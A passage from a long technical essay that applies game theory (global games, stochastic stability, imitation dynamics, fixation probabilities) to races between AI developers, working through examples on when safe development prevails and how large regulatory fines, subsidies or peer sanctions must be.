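Because of the τ⁴ term, private estimates have to improve much faster than public ones to keep the equilibrium unique. With the race's payoffs, 2π becomes roughly 55, because these payoffs depend more on the risk and less on the rival. Private errors must be below about 2.5 points if the published assessment has a typical error of five points, and below about 0.4 points if its typical error is two points.

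More research on risk therefore does not necessarily make the outcome more predictable. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) examines what happens as both private and public information become more precise. If private errors shrink a hundredfold and public errors shrink more than tenfold, the game approaches the original one, and both equilibria remain.

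Even when the equilibrium is unique, a published figure can move the cutoff. Yildiz's lecture notes, *Global Games*, show that if public and private errors shrink in the right proportion, the cutoff can end up anywhere in the range where both equilibria exist, depending on the public signal. In the race, suppose the published figure has an error of five points and each developer's private estimate has an error of 1.7. A developer then gives the published figure only about a tenth of the weight in its combined estimate. But the cutoff is about 0.81 if the published figure is 0.75, and about 0.71 if it is 0.85. A developer whose combined estimate is 0.77 has the same view of the danger in both cases, but it goes Unsafe in the first and Safe in the second because its view of its rival differs.

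### Other kinds of uncertainty

The argument also depends on what the developers are unsure about. In van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts, each hunter might run into a hare by chance, independently of the others. A hunter who has met no hare learns nothing about what the others have met, so the hunters' doubts about each other don't build up, and hunting stag remains an equilibrium if the chance of a hare is small enough. Similarly, at a disaster risk of 0.70, a developer needs to be about 80% sure that its rival will be Safe in order to choose Safe itself. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of having a private reason to go Unsafe, those without such a reason can still all choose Safe, even though Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant.

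Global games therefore apply best to dangers that developers share, such as a flaw in training methods they all use, and are of little use for dangers specific to one company.

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) makes a more general criticism. A choice is *rationalizable* if a player could defend it with some belief about rivals who are also rational. Both choices in a stag hunt are rationalizable. If players may believe anything about the payoffs and each other, a small change in their beliefs can make either choice the only rationalizable one. In the race, two developers who put the risk at 0.70 could each have a chain of suspicions that ends with a rival who thinks disaster is certain, rather than one who thinks it unlikely, and both would then go Safe. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction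 is robust to all such changes only if it holds for every rationalizable choice, so neither Safe nor Unsafe can be robustly predicted here.

Some beliefs are still more plausible than others. Van Damme and Carlsson assumed something close to an ordinary situation, in which several laboratories test for the same hazard, each with its own measurement errors. But anyone using their result has to defend that description of the developers. It fits poorly if the developers' disagreements are public and long-standing. A developer that knows its rival puts the risk at 10% has no reason to think the rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own.

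The result can partly return if developers are unsure how reliable the published figure is. Yildiz considers players who don't know how reliable their shared expectation is. A player whose estimate is far from that expectation concludes that the expectation was wrong and that others have probably noticed too. Players therefore settle on the risk-dominant outcome after a large surprise, but both outcomes may remain possible when estimates are close to what everyone expected.

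In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner find that games with several players or more than two strategies still have a unique outcome as the errors vanish, provided that more caution by one player always encourages more by the others. However, even without public information, that outcome may depend on how the errors are distributed. This could happen in a model where developers choose among several levels of precaution.

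### What shared risk assessments can do

For two developers in the race, the effect of a precise shared assessment depends on the level of risk. If the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78, private estimates alone lead to Unsafe/Unsafe. A shared assessment makes Safe/Safe possible again, so publishing it can do little harm. Above 0.78, private estimates alone would have led to Safe/Safe, and a shared assessment makes Unsafe/Unsafe possible too. A body that publishes an assessment in this higher range has a reason to pair it with something that makes developers expect caution from one another, such as a joint commitment that outsiders can check.

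The assessment should also come from someone other than the developers. Morris and Shin consider players who tell each other what they have observed. Honest exchange can produce the efficient outcome only if a player who doesn't plan to invest has nothing to gain when the other invests. The race fails this condition because T is greater than P, the same reason Aumann gave about promises. An Unsafe developer would like its rival to believe that the danger is high, whatever its own tests show.

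Public information can also emerge without anyone intending to publish an assessment. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge the criticism that prices can act as a shared signal and restore multiple equilibria. Policy can do the same, and *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* studies games in which a policymaker's choices reveal what the policymaker knows. If a regulator suddenly tightens its rules, developers learn something about the risk and that their rivals have seen the same news.

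How an assessor delivers its findings therefore matters, as well as their accuracy. Morris and Shin observe that in financial markets, a conference call with hundreds of participants moves prices more than separate briefings with the same content, because everyone on the call knows what the others have heard. An assessor that briefs each AI company in confidence improves their private estimates. Briefing them together also gives each company a reason to revise its expectations of the others.

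## Developers who copy what works

A second argument for the risk-dominant outcome requires almost no thought from developers, whereas the global-games argument requires them to think hard about one another. In this argument, developers look at what others are doing, move towards whatever seems to work, and sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, those mistakes determine which of the two stable outcomes the industry spends most of its time in.

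### Counting the errors

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young) both made this argument in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica*. A stag hunt from *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates it. In the developers' terms, R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6, so a developer does better with Safe only if more than 60% of its rivals are Safe. Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant by the sum rule.

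Suppose ten developers each play this game against the other nine. In each period, every developer chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Without mistakes, an industry that is all Safe or all Unsafe would stay that way forever.

If three developers in an all-Safe industry slip at once, everyone is still better off with Safe and the industry recovers. If four slip, each remaining Safe developer sees only five Safe rivals out of nine, which is less than 60%, so it switches, and two periods later the whole industry is Unsafe. Moving an all-Unsafe industry to Safe takes seven simultaneous slips.

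| Industry starts | Errors needed at once | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| All Safe | 4 | About once in 500,000 periods |
| All Unsafe | 7 | About once in 860 billion periods |

The industry therefore spends nearly all its time at Unsafe/Unsafe, wherever it began. In a large population of Z developers, leaving Safe/Safe takes about (1 − q*)Z errors and leaving Unsafe/Unsafe takes about q*Z, where q* is the indifference belief. Each extra error required multiplies the probability of leaving by the error rate, so as errors become rarer, the share of time spent in the outcome that takes more errors to leave approaches 100%.

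Young calls such an outcome *stochastically stable*, and Mailath and colleagues call it a long-run equilibrium. With two strategies, it is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because Unsafe/Unsafe takes more errors to leave than Safe/Safe exactly when q* is above one half. The size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction therefore matters even after an industry has reached an equilibrium, because occasional errors keep moving the industry between the basins, and it leaves the larger one less often.

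In Young's version, players need even less information. They know only part of what others have done, and they respond to that. They don't have to know one another's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational.

### The copying rule in AI race models

The models of AI races use a different kind of learning. A developer in them doesn't work out a best reply. It compares itself with another developer and may copy it. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out the results for the rule that Han and colleagues later used for the race, which takes its formula from physics and is known as the Fermi rule. A developer copies another one's strategy with probability

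1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own, and β is the *strength of selection*. Han and colleagues mostly set β at 0.1. A developer then has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round, a 50% chance of copying one that earns the same, and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less. At β = 0, success has no influence on who copies whom.

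Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore let a developer occasionally pick a strategy at random. They assume these random picks are so rare that one strategy always takes over before the next one occurs. The industry then alternates between all Safe and all Unsafe, and the share of time it spends in each state depends on how easily a single developer using the other strategy can convert the rest.

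The *fixation probability* of Safe, ρ_Safe, is the chance that copying eventually makes every developer Safe when only one starts out Safe. Likewise, ρ_Unsafe is the chance that copying eventually makes every developer Unsafe when only one starts out Unsafe. Deriving their ratio takes four steps.

1. Suppose k of the Z developers are Safe. For that number to change, a Safe and an Unsafe developer have to be compared. Under the Fermi rule, an increase is e^(βD) times as likely as a decrease, where D is the average payoff of the Safe developers minus that of the Unsafe ones.
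2. A Safe takeover has to climb from 1 Safe developer to Z, and an Unsafe takeover has to descend from Z − 1 to 0. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of the ratios in step 1 for every k from 1 to Z − 1. It therefore equals e raised to β times the sum of all the values of D.
3. No developer races against itself. A Safe developer meets k − 1 Safe rivals and Z − k Unsafe ones, so it earns ((k − 1)R + (Z − k)S)/(Z − 1) on average. An Unsafe developer meets k Safe rivals and Z − k − 1 Unsafe ones, and earns (kT + (Z − k − 1)P)/(Z − 1).
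4. Adding up the differences gives

ρ_Safe / ρ_Unsafe = exp( (β/2) × [(Z − 2)R + Z·S − Z·T − (Z − 2)P] )

Safe is the more common outcome in the long run when the expression in square brackets is positive. In a large population, Z − 2 and Z are nearly equal, so the expression has the same sign as R + S − T − P, and the condition becomes the sum rule. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that under the Fermi rule this link between payoffs and the long-run outcome holds for any strength of selection. For the Moran process, an older model in which successful types reproduce more, they derive it only for weak selection, where success has little influence on reproduction.

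β still determines how lopsided the result is. With only two strategies and equally frequent experiments in both directions, the share of time that the industry is Safe is ρ_Safe/(ρ_Safe + ρ_Unsafe). The table gives this share for 100 developers in the race with s = 1.5 and the usual example values, at three strengths of selection that Han and colleagues tried.

| Probability of disaster | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
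|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 80% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The favored strategy switches at 0.78 in every column, but when developers give little weight to success, the population is only slightly more likely to play one strategy than the other. Safe can therefore be risk-dominant when the industry is Safe only 56% of the time.

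Values of β from different papers may not be comparable. Traulsen and colleagues sum each player's payoffs over all its games, while Han and colleagues average them. Summing makes selection Z − 1 times as strong at the same β, but it doesn't change which strategy the formula favours.

The ratio is also less informative in chicken, where the population settles into a mixture of the two strategies. A finite population must eventually adopt a single strategy, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. A population of developers could therefore stay mixed for longer than any period of practical interest, whichever strategy has the higher fixation probability.

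### The one-third rule

Another condition in this literature looks similar and is easy to confuse with risk dominance. It comes from Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. They compare a newcomer's fixation probability with 1/Z, the chance it would have if its strategy made no difference. The *one-third rule* applies to coordination games in large populations where selection is weak. According to the rule, a Safe newcomer does better than chance when q* is below 1/3, or equivalently when

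R + 2S > T + 2P

The weights reflect how often an invading player meets each strategy. Traulsen and Hauert explain that over the course of an invasion, such a player has on average a third of its interactions with players using its own strategy and two-thirds with players using the other.

Risk dominance compares the two newcomers, so a strategy can be risk-dominant even if its newcomers do worse than chance. For the race with s = 1.5, the two conditions give four ranges of risk in which both Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are equilibria.

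| Probability of disaster | q* | Safe newcomer | Unsafe newcomer | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 0.73 | Above 2/3 | Worse than chance | Better than chance | Unsafe/Unsafe |
| 0.73 to 0.78 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Worse than chance | Worse than chance | Unsafe/Unsafe |
| 0.78 to 0.83 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Worse than chance | Worse than chance | Safe/Safe |
| 0.83 to 0.99 | Below 1/3 | Better than chance | Worse than chance | Safe/Safe |

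The rule fails when selection is strong. At a risk of 0.9, q* is about 0.17 with the small terms included, so under the rule a Safe newcomer among 99 Unsafe developers should have more than a 1% chance of taking over, as it does when selection is weak (1.3% at β = 0.001). At β = 0.1, its chance is only about 1 in 6,600, because the first Safe developers lose badly to their many Unsafe rivals and few others copy them. Safe is still far more common in the long run, since an Unsafe newcomer among Safe developers has a much smaller chance of taking over. "Favoured" in a finite population can therefore mean either that a strategy's chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z or that it exceeds the chance of the reverse takeover.

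### When there are only a few developers

Han describes the simulated population as 100 development teams, which could be companies or nations. Far fewer than 100 companies compete to build the most powerful AI systems. The condition for Safe to be favoured can be rearranged to show what this does:

R + S − T − P > 2(R − P)/Z

In a stag hunt R is greater than P, so the right-hand side is positive and a small population makes the test harder for Safe to pass. The correction is largest when the developers gain the most from all being Safe. Traulsen and colleagues use a stag hunt with 20 players and R = 4, S = 1, T = 3, P = 2. The sum rule gives an exact tie, at 5 against 5, but the finite-population condition favours defection, which here means Unsafe.

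For a race with a large prize, the threshold becomes p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/((3Z − 2)s). At s = 1.5 it takes these values:

| Developers in the population (Z) | Safe is favoured above |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

With the small terms included, the threshold for five developers is 0.84. At a risk of 0.80, the sum rule favours Safe, but five developers who copy one another will be Unsafe more often than Safe.

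Suppose there are only two developers, both Safe, and the risk is 0.80, so that R is 51, T is 30.5 and S is 0.6. If one switches to Unsafe, its payoff falls from 51 to 30.5, and a developer that cared about its own profit would switch back. But the rival's payoff falls further, from 51 to 0.6. A copier sees only that Unsafe earns 30.5 and Safe earns 0.6, so it copies Unsafe. In a population of 100, this effect nearly disappears because one Unsafe developer hardly lowers the average payoff of the other 99.

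The table assumes that the five developers race in pairs. If all five are in the same race instead, any Unsafe developer beats every Safe one, so in a mixed industry the Unsafe developers always have the higher expected payoff. Copying then favours Unsafe at every risk short of near-certain disaster. Han and colleagues' formula for races between several developers doesn't show this, because it assumes that each race draws a few competitors from a much larger population.

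The model also suits a small industry less well because its copying rule uses average payoffs, while developers see only actual results. At a risk of 0.7, an Unsafe developer with a Safe rival earns 45.7 on average, but any single race pays either 152.4, with a probability of 30%, or nothing. The average would become clear if a hundred developers raced repeatedly, but if five developers had each raced only once or twice, what they copied would depend on who had been lucky.

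The model also applies only if there are many races with similar payoffs, so that success in one is a guide to the next. That is plausible for a series of product markets, such as coding assistants or medical imaging, but much less so for a single race to the most powerful system. A company with four known rivals also has good reason to think about how they would respond, and developers who only copy don't do this. The model better fits the many smaller companies that build on other people's AI systems, and habits such as how much testing is normal before a release. For a few large developers, reasoning about beliefs is probably the better starting point.

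### Errors that depend on how well things are going

The counting argument assumes that developers make errors equally often whatever the state of the industry. Bergin and Lipman question this. If "errors" are really experiments, they suggest, players might experiment less when everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game than when everyone is stuck at the worse equilibrium.

Suppose the error rate in the stag hunt is ε when most players are Unsafe and ε^a when most are Safe. In a large population, any a above 3/2 reverses the prediction and makes Safe/Safe the long-run outcome. For the ten developers, the cut-off is 7/4. If a = 2 and the error rate is 1% in an Unsafe industry, it is 0.01% in a Safe one. Four Safe developers then make errors simultaneously about once in 48 trillion periods, and the industry is Safe about 98% of the time.

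Bergin and Lipman's general result is much stronger. For any long-run outcome that the process allows without errors, some pattern of small error rates leads to it. The model's precise prediction therefore depends entirely on how often errors are assumed to happen in each state.

One reply is that the error rates have to differ greatly between states to change the prediction. Bergin and Lipman themselves note that if the error rate in one state is always a fixed multiple of the rate in another, the long-run prediction stays the same as both rates become small. With ten developers and a 1% error rate in an Unsafe industry, errors in a Safe industry would have to be about 37 times rarer to make the two outcomes equally common. A tenfold difference would leave the industry Unsafe more than 99% of the time.

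The original prediction becomes stronger if developers are less likely to make mistakes that would lose them more, a plausible pattern that Bergin and Lipman also mention. In the race at a risk of 0.7, a developer who is the only one to leave Unsafe/Unsafe loses about four times as much as one who is the only one to leave Safe/Safe. Mistaken departures from Unsafe/Unsafe would then be rarer than those from Safe/Safe, which would make the risk-dominant outcome even harder to leave.

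Neither reply shows which pattern is right. Bergin and Lipman conclude that anyone using this kind of argument needs a model of why the errors happen. For AI developers, that means asking what would make a company abandon the industry's habits. A new company short of money might skip precautions in a careful industry, while a frightening accident might make one company cautious in a careless industry. These events have different causes, and one may be much more common than the other.

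### Copying whoever did best

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo objected in 1996 that imitation can select the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one. In the counting argument, each player's success depends on the whole population, but in their model players meet in random pairs and then copy whoever did best, so success depends partly on who happens to meet whom.

Suppose all ten developers are Unsafe and earn 6 each, and then two of them switch to Safe by mistake and happen to be paired. Both earn 8, more than anyone else, so everyone copies them. Two errors can therefore move all ten to Safe, but leaving Safe/Safe takes at least five errors at once, because as long as any two Safe developers meet, they earn 8 and the others copy them. This makes Safe/Safe the harder outcome to leave, even though the earlier count favoured Unsafe/Unsafe.

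In an AI race, this objection depends on what the developers can see. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.7 and developers copy whoever earned the most. A single Unsafe developer in a Safe industry has a 30% chance of escaping disaster. If it does, it earns 152.4 while the others earn 51 or less, and everyone copies it. In an Unsafe industry, a single Safe developer earns only 0.6, so the other nine copy it only if disaster ruins all of them, which has about a 4% chance of happening. One error can therefore end either outcome, but it is about seven times as likely to end Safe/Safe. If errors are rare, the industry is Unsafe about 88% of the time in the long run.

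The result changes again if developers discount a winner's success for the risk it took. They would then value a lone Unsafe developer's result at 45.7, which is less than 51, and Robson and Vega-Redondo's reasoning would favour Safe/Safe. So copying the best performer can lead to either outcome. Published information about near-misses could affect which one occurs, because without it developers cannot tell a lucky company from a well-run one.

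### How long the long run is

The prediction is about where an industry spends its time on average over a very long period. *Coalitional stochastic stability*, a paper on errors that groups of players make together, cites Glenn Ellison's 1993 observation that random errors can take an "incredibly long" time to move a population from one equilibrium to the other. In the example with ten developers, even the easier move takes about 500,000 periods.

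The race model has the same problem. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and a risk of 0.9, Safe has a 1 in 6,600 chance of spreading from one developer to an otherwise Unsafe industry. If one developer tried Safe each year, the industry would take about 6,600 years on average to become Safe. Yet this race is well inside the model's compliance zone, where Han and colleagues consider regulation unnecessary.

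A smaller industry switches to Safe much faster. With five developers and the same settings, a Safe newcomer has about a 16% chance of taking over, so the switch takes roughly six attempts on average. But an Unsafe newcomer then has about a 1% chance of reversing it. In the long run, the industry would be Safe about 94% of the time, whereas one with 100 developers would be Safe almost always.

Ellison's own solution was local interaction. With the ten developers arranged in a ring, each competes only with its two neighbours and chooses the best reply to them. A Safe developer with one Unsafe neighbour then averages 4 and would get 5 by switching. So if two adjacent developers in a Safe ring choose Unsafe by mistake in the same period, they keep each other Unsafe, their neighbours follow, and the change spreads around the ring. With a 1% error rate, two adjacent developers make this mistake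 together about once in 1,000 periods, while the four simultaneous errors needed when everyone competes with everyone occur about once in 500,000. Two adjacent errors would still be enough in a much larger ring.

Companies that compete in separate regions or specialised markets might resemble a ring. The leading AI developers mostly compete for the same customers, so local interaction probably does little to speed up convergence among them. Over a decade or two, the strategies these developers start with are likely to matter more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

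### Who meets and copies whom

The last objection is that the sum rule gives equal weight to all four payoffs only because everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else. Corina Tarnita and co-authors showed in 2009 that, when selection is weak, the condition for a wide range of population structures is

σR + S > T + σP

where σ is a number that depends on the structure and the copying rule but not on the payoffs. A structure that brings developers with the same strategy together raises σ, because R and P are what they earn when they meet their own kind. The finite-population condition has the same form, with σ = (Z − 2)/Z.

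For a race with a large prize, the condition becomes p_r > 1 − σ/((σ + 2)s). At s = 1.5 this gives:

| Population | σ | Safe is favoured above |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, everyone meets everyone | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Very many developers, everyone meets everyone | 1 | 0.78 |
| Very many developers, each with four neighbours who compete to replace it if it drops out | 5/3 | 0.70 |
| Limit as σ becomes very large | – | 0.33 |

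The limit is the risk above which Safe/Safe gives a higher payoff than Unsafe/Unsafe. When σ is high enough, the condition therefore measures payoff dominance instead of risk dominance. At a risk of 0.75, the second and third rows have identical payoffs, but Unsafe is favoured in the second and Safe in the third.

How much this matters depends on how developers learn. In the third row, a developer drops out and its neighbours compete to replace it, with more successful neighbours more likely to win. If developers instead compare themselves in pairs, as in the race model, σ stays at 1 on a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. This agrees with the simulations in which a square grid hardly moved the zone boundaries. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that if developers choose best replies and make errors at a uniform rate, the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant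 strategy is stochastically stable on any network.

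## How large a fine or subsidy must be

A regulator that expects developers to end up at Unsafe/Unsafe can try to change their payoffs, most simply by fining Unsafe development. A developer deciding in advance cares about the *expected fine* F, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the regulator detects Unsafe development. If the penalty is $100 million and the chance of detection is one in four, F is $25 million.

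### Three thresholds for a fine

The fine lowers both T and P by F, so greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) each fall by F. This gives three thresholds.

- Safe/Safe becomes an equilibrium when F exceeds greed.
- The sum rule favours Safe when R + S > (T − F) + (P − F), which means that F exceeds the average of greed and fear.
- Safe becomes dominant when F exceeds the larger of greed and fear.

In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, greed is 1 and fear is 2, so the thresholds are 1, 1.5 and 2. Between 1 and 2 the game is a stag hunt. The confidence that a developer needs in its rival, written in terms of greed and fear before the fine, is

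q* = (fear − F) / (fear − greed)

Each 0.1 added to the fine lowers q* by ten percentage points. At F = 1.1 a developer must be more than 90% sure that its rival will be Safe, while at F = 1.9 it need only be more than 10% sure.

The fine needed depends on where the industry starts. If developers have no settled habits and the arguments for risk dominance hold, a fine slightly above 1.5 should be enough. But if every developer already plays Unsafe, a fine of 1.6 gives none of them a reason to switch alone, and the industry could stay that way for a very long time. Only a fine above 2 removes the Unsafe/Unsafe equilibrium.

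That higher fine could be temporary. Once every developer plays Safe, the regulator could lower F to any value above 1, and no developer would gain by switching back alone. But the closer F is to 1, the less a developer must doubt that its rival will stay Safe before it switches.

### When greed is larger than fear

Now let T be 5 and P be 1, with R and S unchanged. Greed is 2 and fear is 1. Their average is still 1.5, so the sum rule gives the same answer as before at every level of the fine, but the games that arise as the fine increases are different.

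| Expected fine F | T = 4, P = 2 | T = 5, P = 1 | Sum rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 1.25 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 75% confidence | Chicken, 25% of developers Safe | Unsafe |
| 1.75 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 25% confidence | Chicken, 75% of developers Safe | Safe |
| 2.25 | Safe dominant | Safe dominant | Safe |

At F = 1.75 in the second game, the sum rule favours Safe by 3 to 2.5, but a developer with a Safe rival earns 3.25 from Unsafe and only 3 from Safe. In a large population that shifts towards whichever strategy earns more, a quarter of developers continue to skip precautions and pay the fine. A regulator who relied on the sum rule would set the fine too low to get full compliance.

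Small changes in the fine also have different effects in the two games. In chicken, each increase moves a few more developers to Safe, and each cut moves some back. In a stag hunt, small increases may change nothing until the fine is large enough to move the whole industry to Safe.

In the race model with a large prize, S is close to zero and T is twice P, so greed minus fear is about P − R. Fear therefore exceeds greed whenever Safe/Safe pays more than Unsafe/Unsafe, which is true throughout the dilemma zone. As the fine rises in that zone, the game passes through a stag hunt, and the sum rule is a reasonable guide. In the innovation zone, the game passes through chicken instead.

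### The size of the fine in the race

Suppose that, in the race with s = 1.5, the regulator charges the fine once per race, whether or not a disaster follows. An Unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, so a total expected fine of X costs it Xs/W per round. We can then write the three thresholds as shares of the prize, B.

| Probability of disaster | Safe/Safe is an equilibrium | Sum rule favours Safe | Safe is dominant |
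|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.7 | No fine needed | 6% | 15% |

These are expected fines, so the actual penalty must be larger when detection is uncertain. At a risk of 0.5, a regulator that detects only one Unsafe developer in ten must set the penalty at more than twice the prize to satisfy the sum rule. Even with certain detection, a developer bankrupted by a disaster cannot pay, which doubles the required fine at the same risk from 21% of the prize to 42%.

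A penalty tied to current revenue has much less effect. Han and colleagues report that their results on incentives still hold if an Unsafe developer sometimes gets caught and loses everything it earned in that round. At a risk of 0.5, the sum rule requires an expected fine of about 32 per round. An Unsafe developer's revenue is at most 2.4 per round, so losing all of it every round would be far too little to offset the prize.

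### Fining only some developers

A regulator may have power over one developer but not its rival, for instance because the rival is in another country. In the prisoner's dilemma above, fining only one developer cannot produce Safe/Safe. The rival pays no fine, so it chooses Unsafe whatever the first developer does. A fine above 2 makes the first developer choose Safe while its rival stays Unsafe.

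A stag hunt is more forgiving. Take van Damme's example, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, where greed is −1 and fear is 2. Safe/Safe is risk-dominant when the two developers' indifference beliefs add up to less than 1. With separate fines for A and B, that condition becomes

F_A + F_B > greed + fear

The right-hand side is 1, so fining both developers 0.5 has the same effect on risk dominance as fining one of them 1 and the other nothing. A larger fine on one developer can replace a fine on the other because it also changes what the other expects the first to do. This requires the second developer to know about the fine and believe that the first will respond to it.

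### Subsidies and cheaper precautions

A subsidy of F for every Safe developer raises R and S by F. Greed and fear each fall by F, so the three thresholds are the same as for a fine. Cutting the cost of precautions by F has the same effect. A regulator could combine the tools, for example by meeting a threshold of 1.5 with a fine of 1 and a subsidy of 0.5.

The equivalence also holds among developers who copy one another. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, derive the incentive needed for a population to spend a chosen share of its time cooperating. Rewards and punishments enter their formula identically, because copying depends only on the difference between payoffs. With Z developers, Safe is the more common outcome when

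F > [Z(greed + fear)/2 + (R − P)] / (Z − 1)

In a very large population, the required fine is the average of greed and fear. For the prisoner's dilemma with thresholds 1, 1.5 and 2, it is 1.53 with 100 developers and 2.13 with five. With five copiers, the fine must be larger than the one that makes Safe dominant for a developer who cares only about its own profit, because a copier also values a rival's loss.

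A more ambitious target requires a larger F under the same formula. For 100 developers to be Safe 90% of the time, F must rise by 0.22 when the strength of selection is 0.1, and by 2.2 when it is 0.01. When selection is weak, developers are little influenced by who is doing well, so even a large incentive has little effect on them.

The funder of a subsidy pays more as more developers choose Safe, while developers pay no fines if they all comply. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) compares the two for an institution that pays each time it rewards or punishes someone. In the paper's cooperation games, rewarding costs less in total when the incentive is too weak to favour cooperation, because there are few cooperators to reward. Punishing costs less once the incentive is strong enough to favour cooperation. These totals count spending only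 while both strategies are present. A real subsidy would usually continue after every developer had chosen Safe, which strengthens the case for fines.

Duong and Han also show that the smallest sufficient incentive isn't always the cheapest. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the total cost rises with the size of the incentive, then falls, then rises again. A somewhat larger incentive can save money by getting the population to switch strategies sooner.

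Fines also reduce developers' earnings and may drive some developers out of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Minimum safety levels raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers common failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. To reduce catastrophic risks, a regulator might accept losing a supplier that cannot afford the required safety measures.

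In the race, precautions cost 1 per round. Removing that cost would lower the risk at which Safe becomes risk-dominant only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.766. The time precautions take matters much more. If faster testing reduced an Unsafe developer's relative speed from 1.5 to 1.2, the threshold would fall to about 0.72, though faster testing could never bring it below two-thirds.

### When rivals do the punishing

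Developers might also punish each other. Suppose a Safe developer imposes a loss f on an Unsafe rival and spends k to do so. The sanction applies only when Safe meets Unsafe, so it lowers T by f and S by k, and leaves R and P alone. The sum rule becomes R + S − k > T − f + P, or

f − k > greed + fear

In the prisoner's dilemma with greed 1 and fear 2, a punisher who gives up 1 unit of payoff has to reduce the rival's payoff by more than 4. An official fine needs an expected value of only 1.5. Rivals' sanctions have to be larger because two Unsafe developers never punish each other and because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

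Peer punishment, like a fine, makes Safe/Safe an equilibrium once f exceeds greed, so it can protect an industry that is already safe. But a developer that is Safe alone ends up with −1 instead of 0, which makes leaving Unsafe/Unsafe even less attractive than before. Peer punishment of any size therefore cannot make Safe dominant here or move an industry out of Unsafe/Unsafe.

In their 2020 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues apply peer punishment to the race. Punishers always play Safe. When they see a rival act unsafely, they slow it down from the next round on, which also slows their own progress. A company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

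Suppose first that both developers lose the same amount of speed, at least s, which is the Unsafe developer's whole speed. Then neither finishes, so neither wins the prize. With payoffs in units of B/W and the small terms dropped, R is 1/2, S and T are both 0, and P is (1 − p_r)s/2. The sum rule reduces to R > P, so Safe punishers are risk-dominant whenever Safe/Safe has a higher payoff than Unsafe/Unsafe, and the dilemma zone disappears. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.5, no amount of trust was enough before, but a developer now does better as a Safe punisher if it is more than 43% sure that its rival will be one too.

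This wasteful sanction works so well because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has already lost the race. Giving up speed barely reduces the Safe developer's payoff, while its rival loses the entire prize. So f is large and k is close to zero, even though both lose the same amount of speed. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cooperation problems, where punishment helps only if it reduces the punisher's payoff much less than the target's.

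Milder sanctions shrink the dilemma zone without removing it. For a slowdown of x, smaller than s, their condition in a long race is approximately

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x)

| Speed that each loses (s = 1.5) | Safe punishers are risk-dominant above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

Halving the Unsafe developer's speed removes only a quarter of the dilemma zone. Most of the benefit comes from sanctions that nearly stop it. (The paper describes the condition as easier to meet when the race has fewer rounds. Its own algebra implies the opposite, but its advice to slow Unsafe rivals as much as possible is right.)

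In simulations within the dilemma zone, punishment makes unsafe development less common, but unsafe development keeps returning. When all developers are Safe, there is no one to punish, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same, and the share of punishers can fall by chance. Unsafe developers can then invade. The population therefore cycles from punishers to non-punishing Safe developers to Unsafe developers, and back to punishers where the sanction is strong enough.

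### Punishing too much

If a sanction slows the target much more than the punisher, it can also suppress risk-taking that would benefit developers. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.2, two Unsafe developers earn 0.6 each in units of B/W, and two Safe ones earn 0.5 each. If a Safe punisher lowers its own speed by 0.2 to lower an Unsafe rival's by 1, their speeds become 0.8 and 0.5, so the punisher wins the race and earns 0.8. Each developer then does better as a Safe punisher, whichever strategy its rival chooses, even though both would earn more if both were Unsafe.

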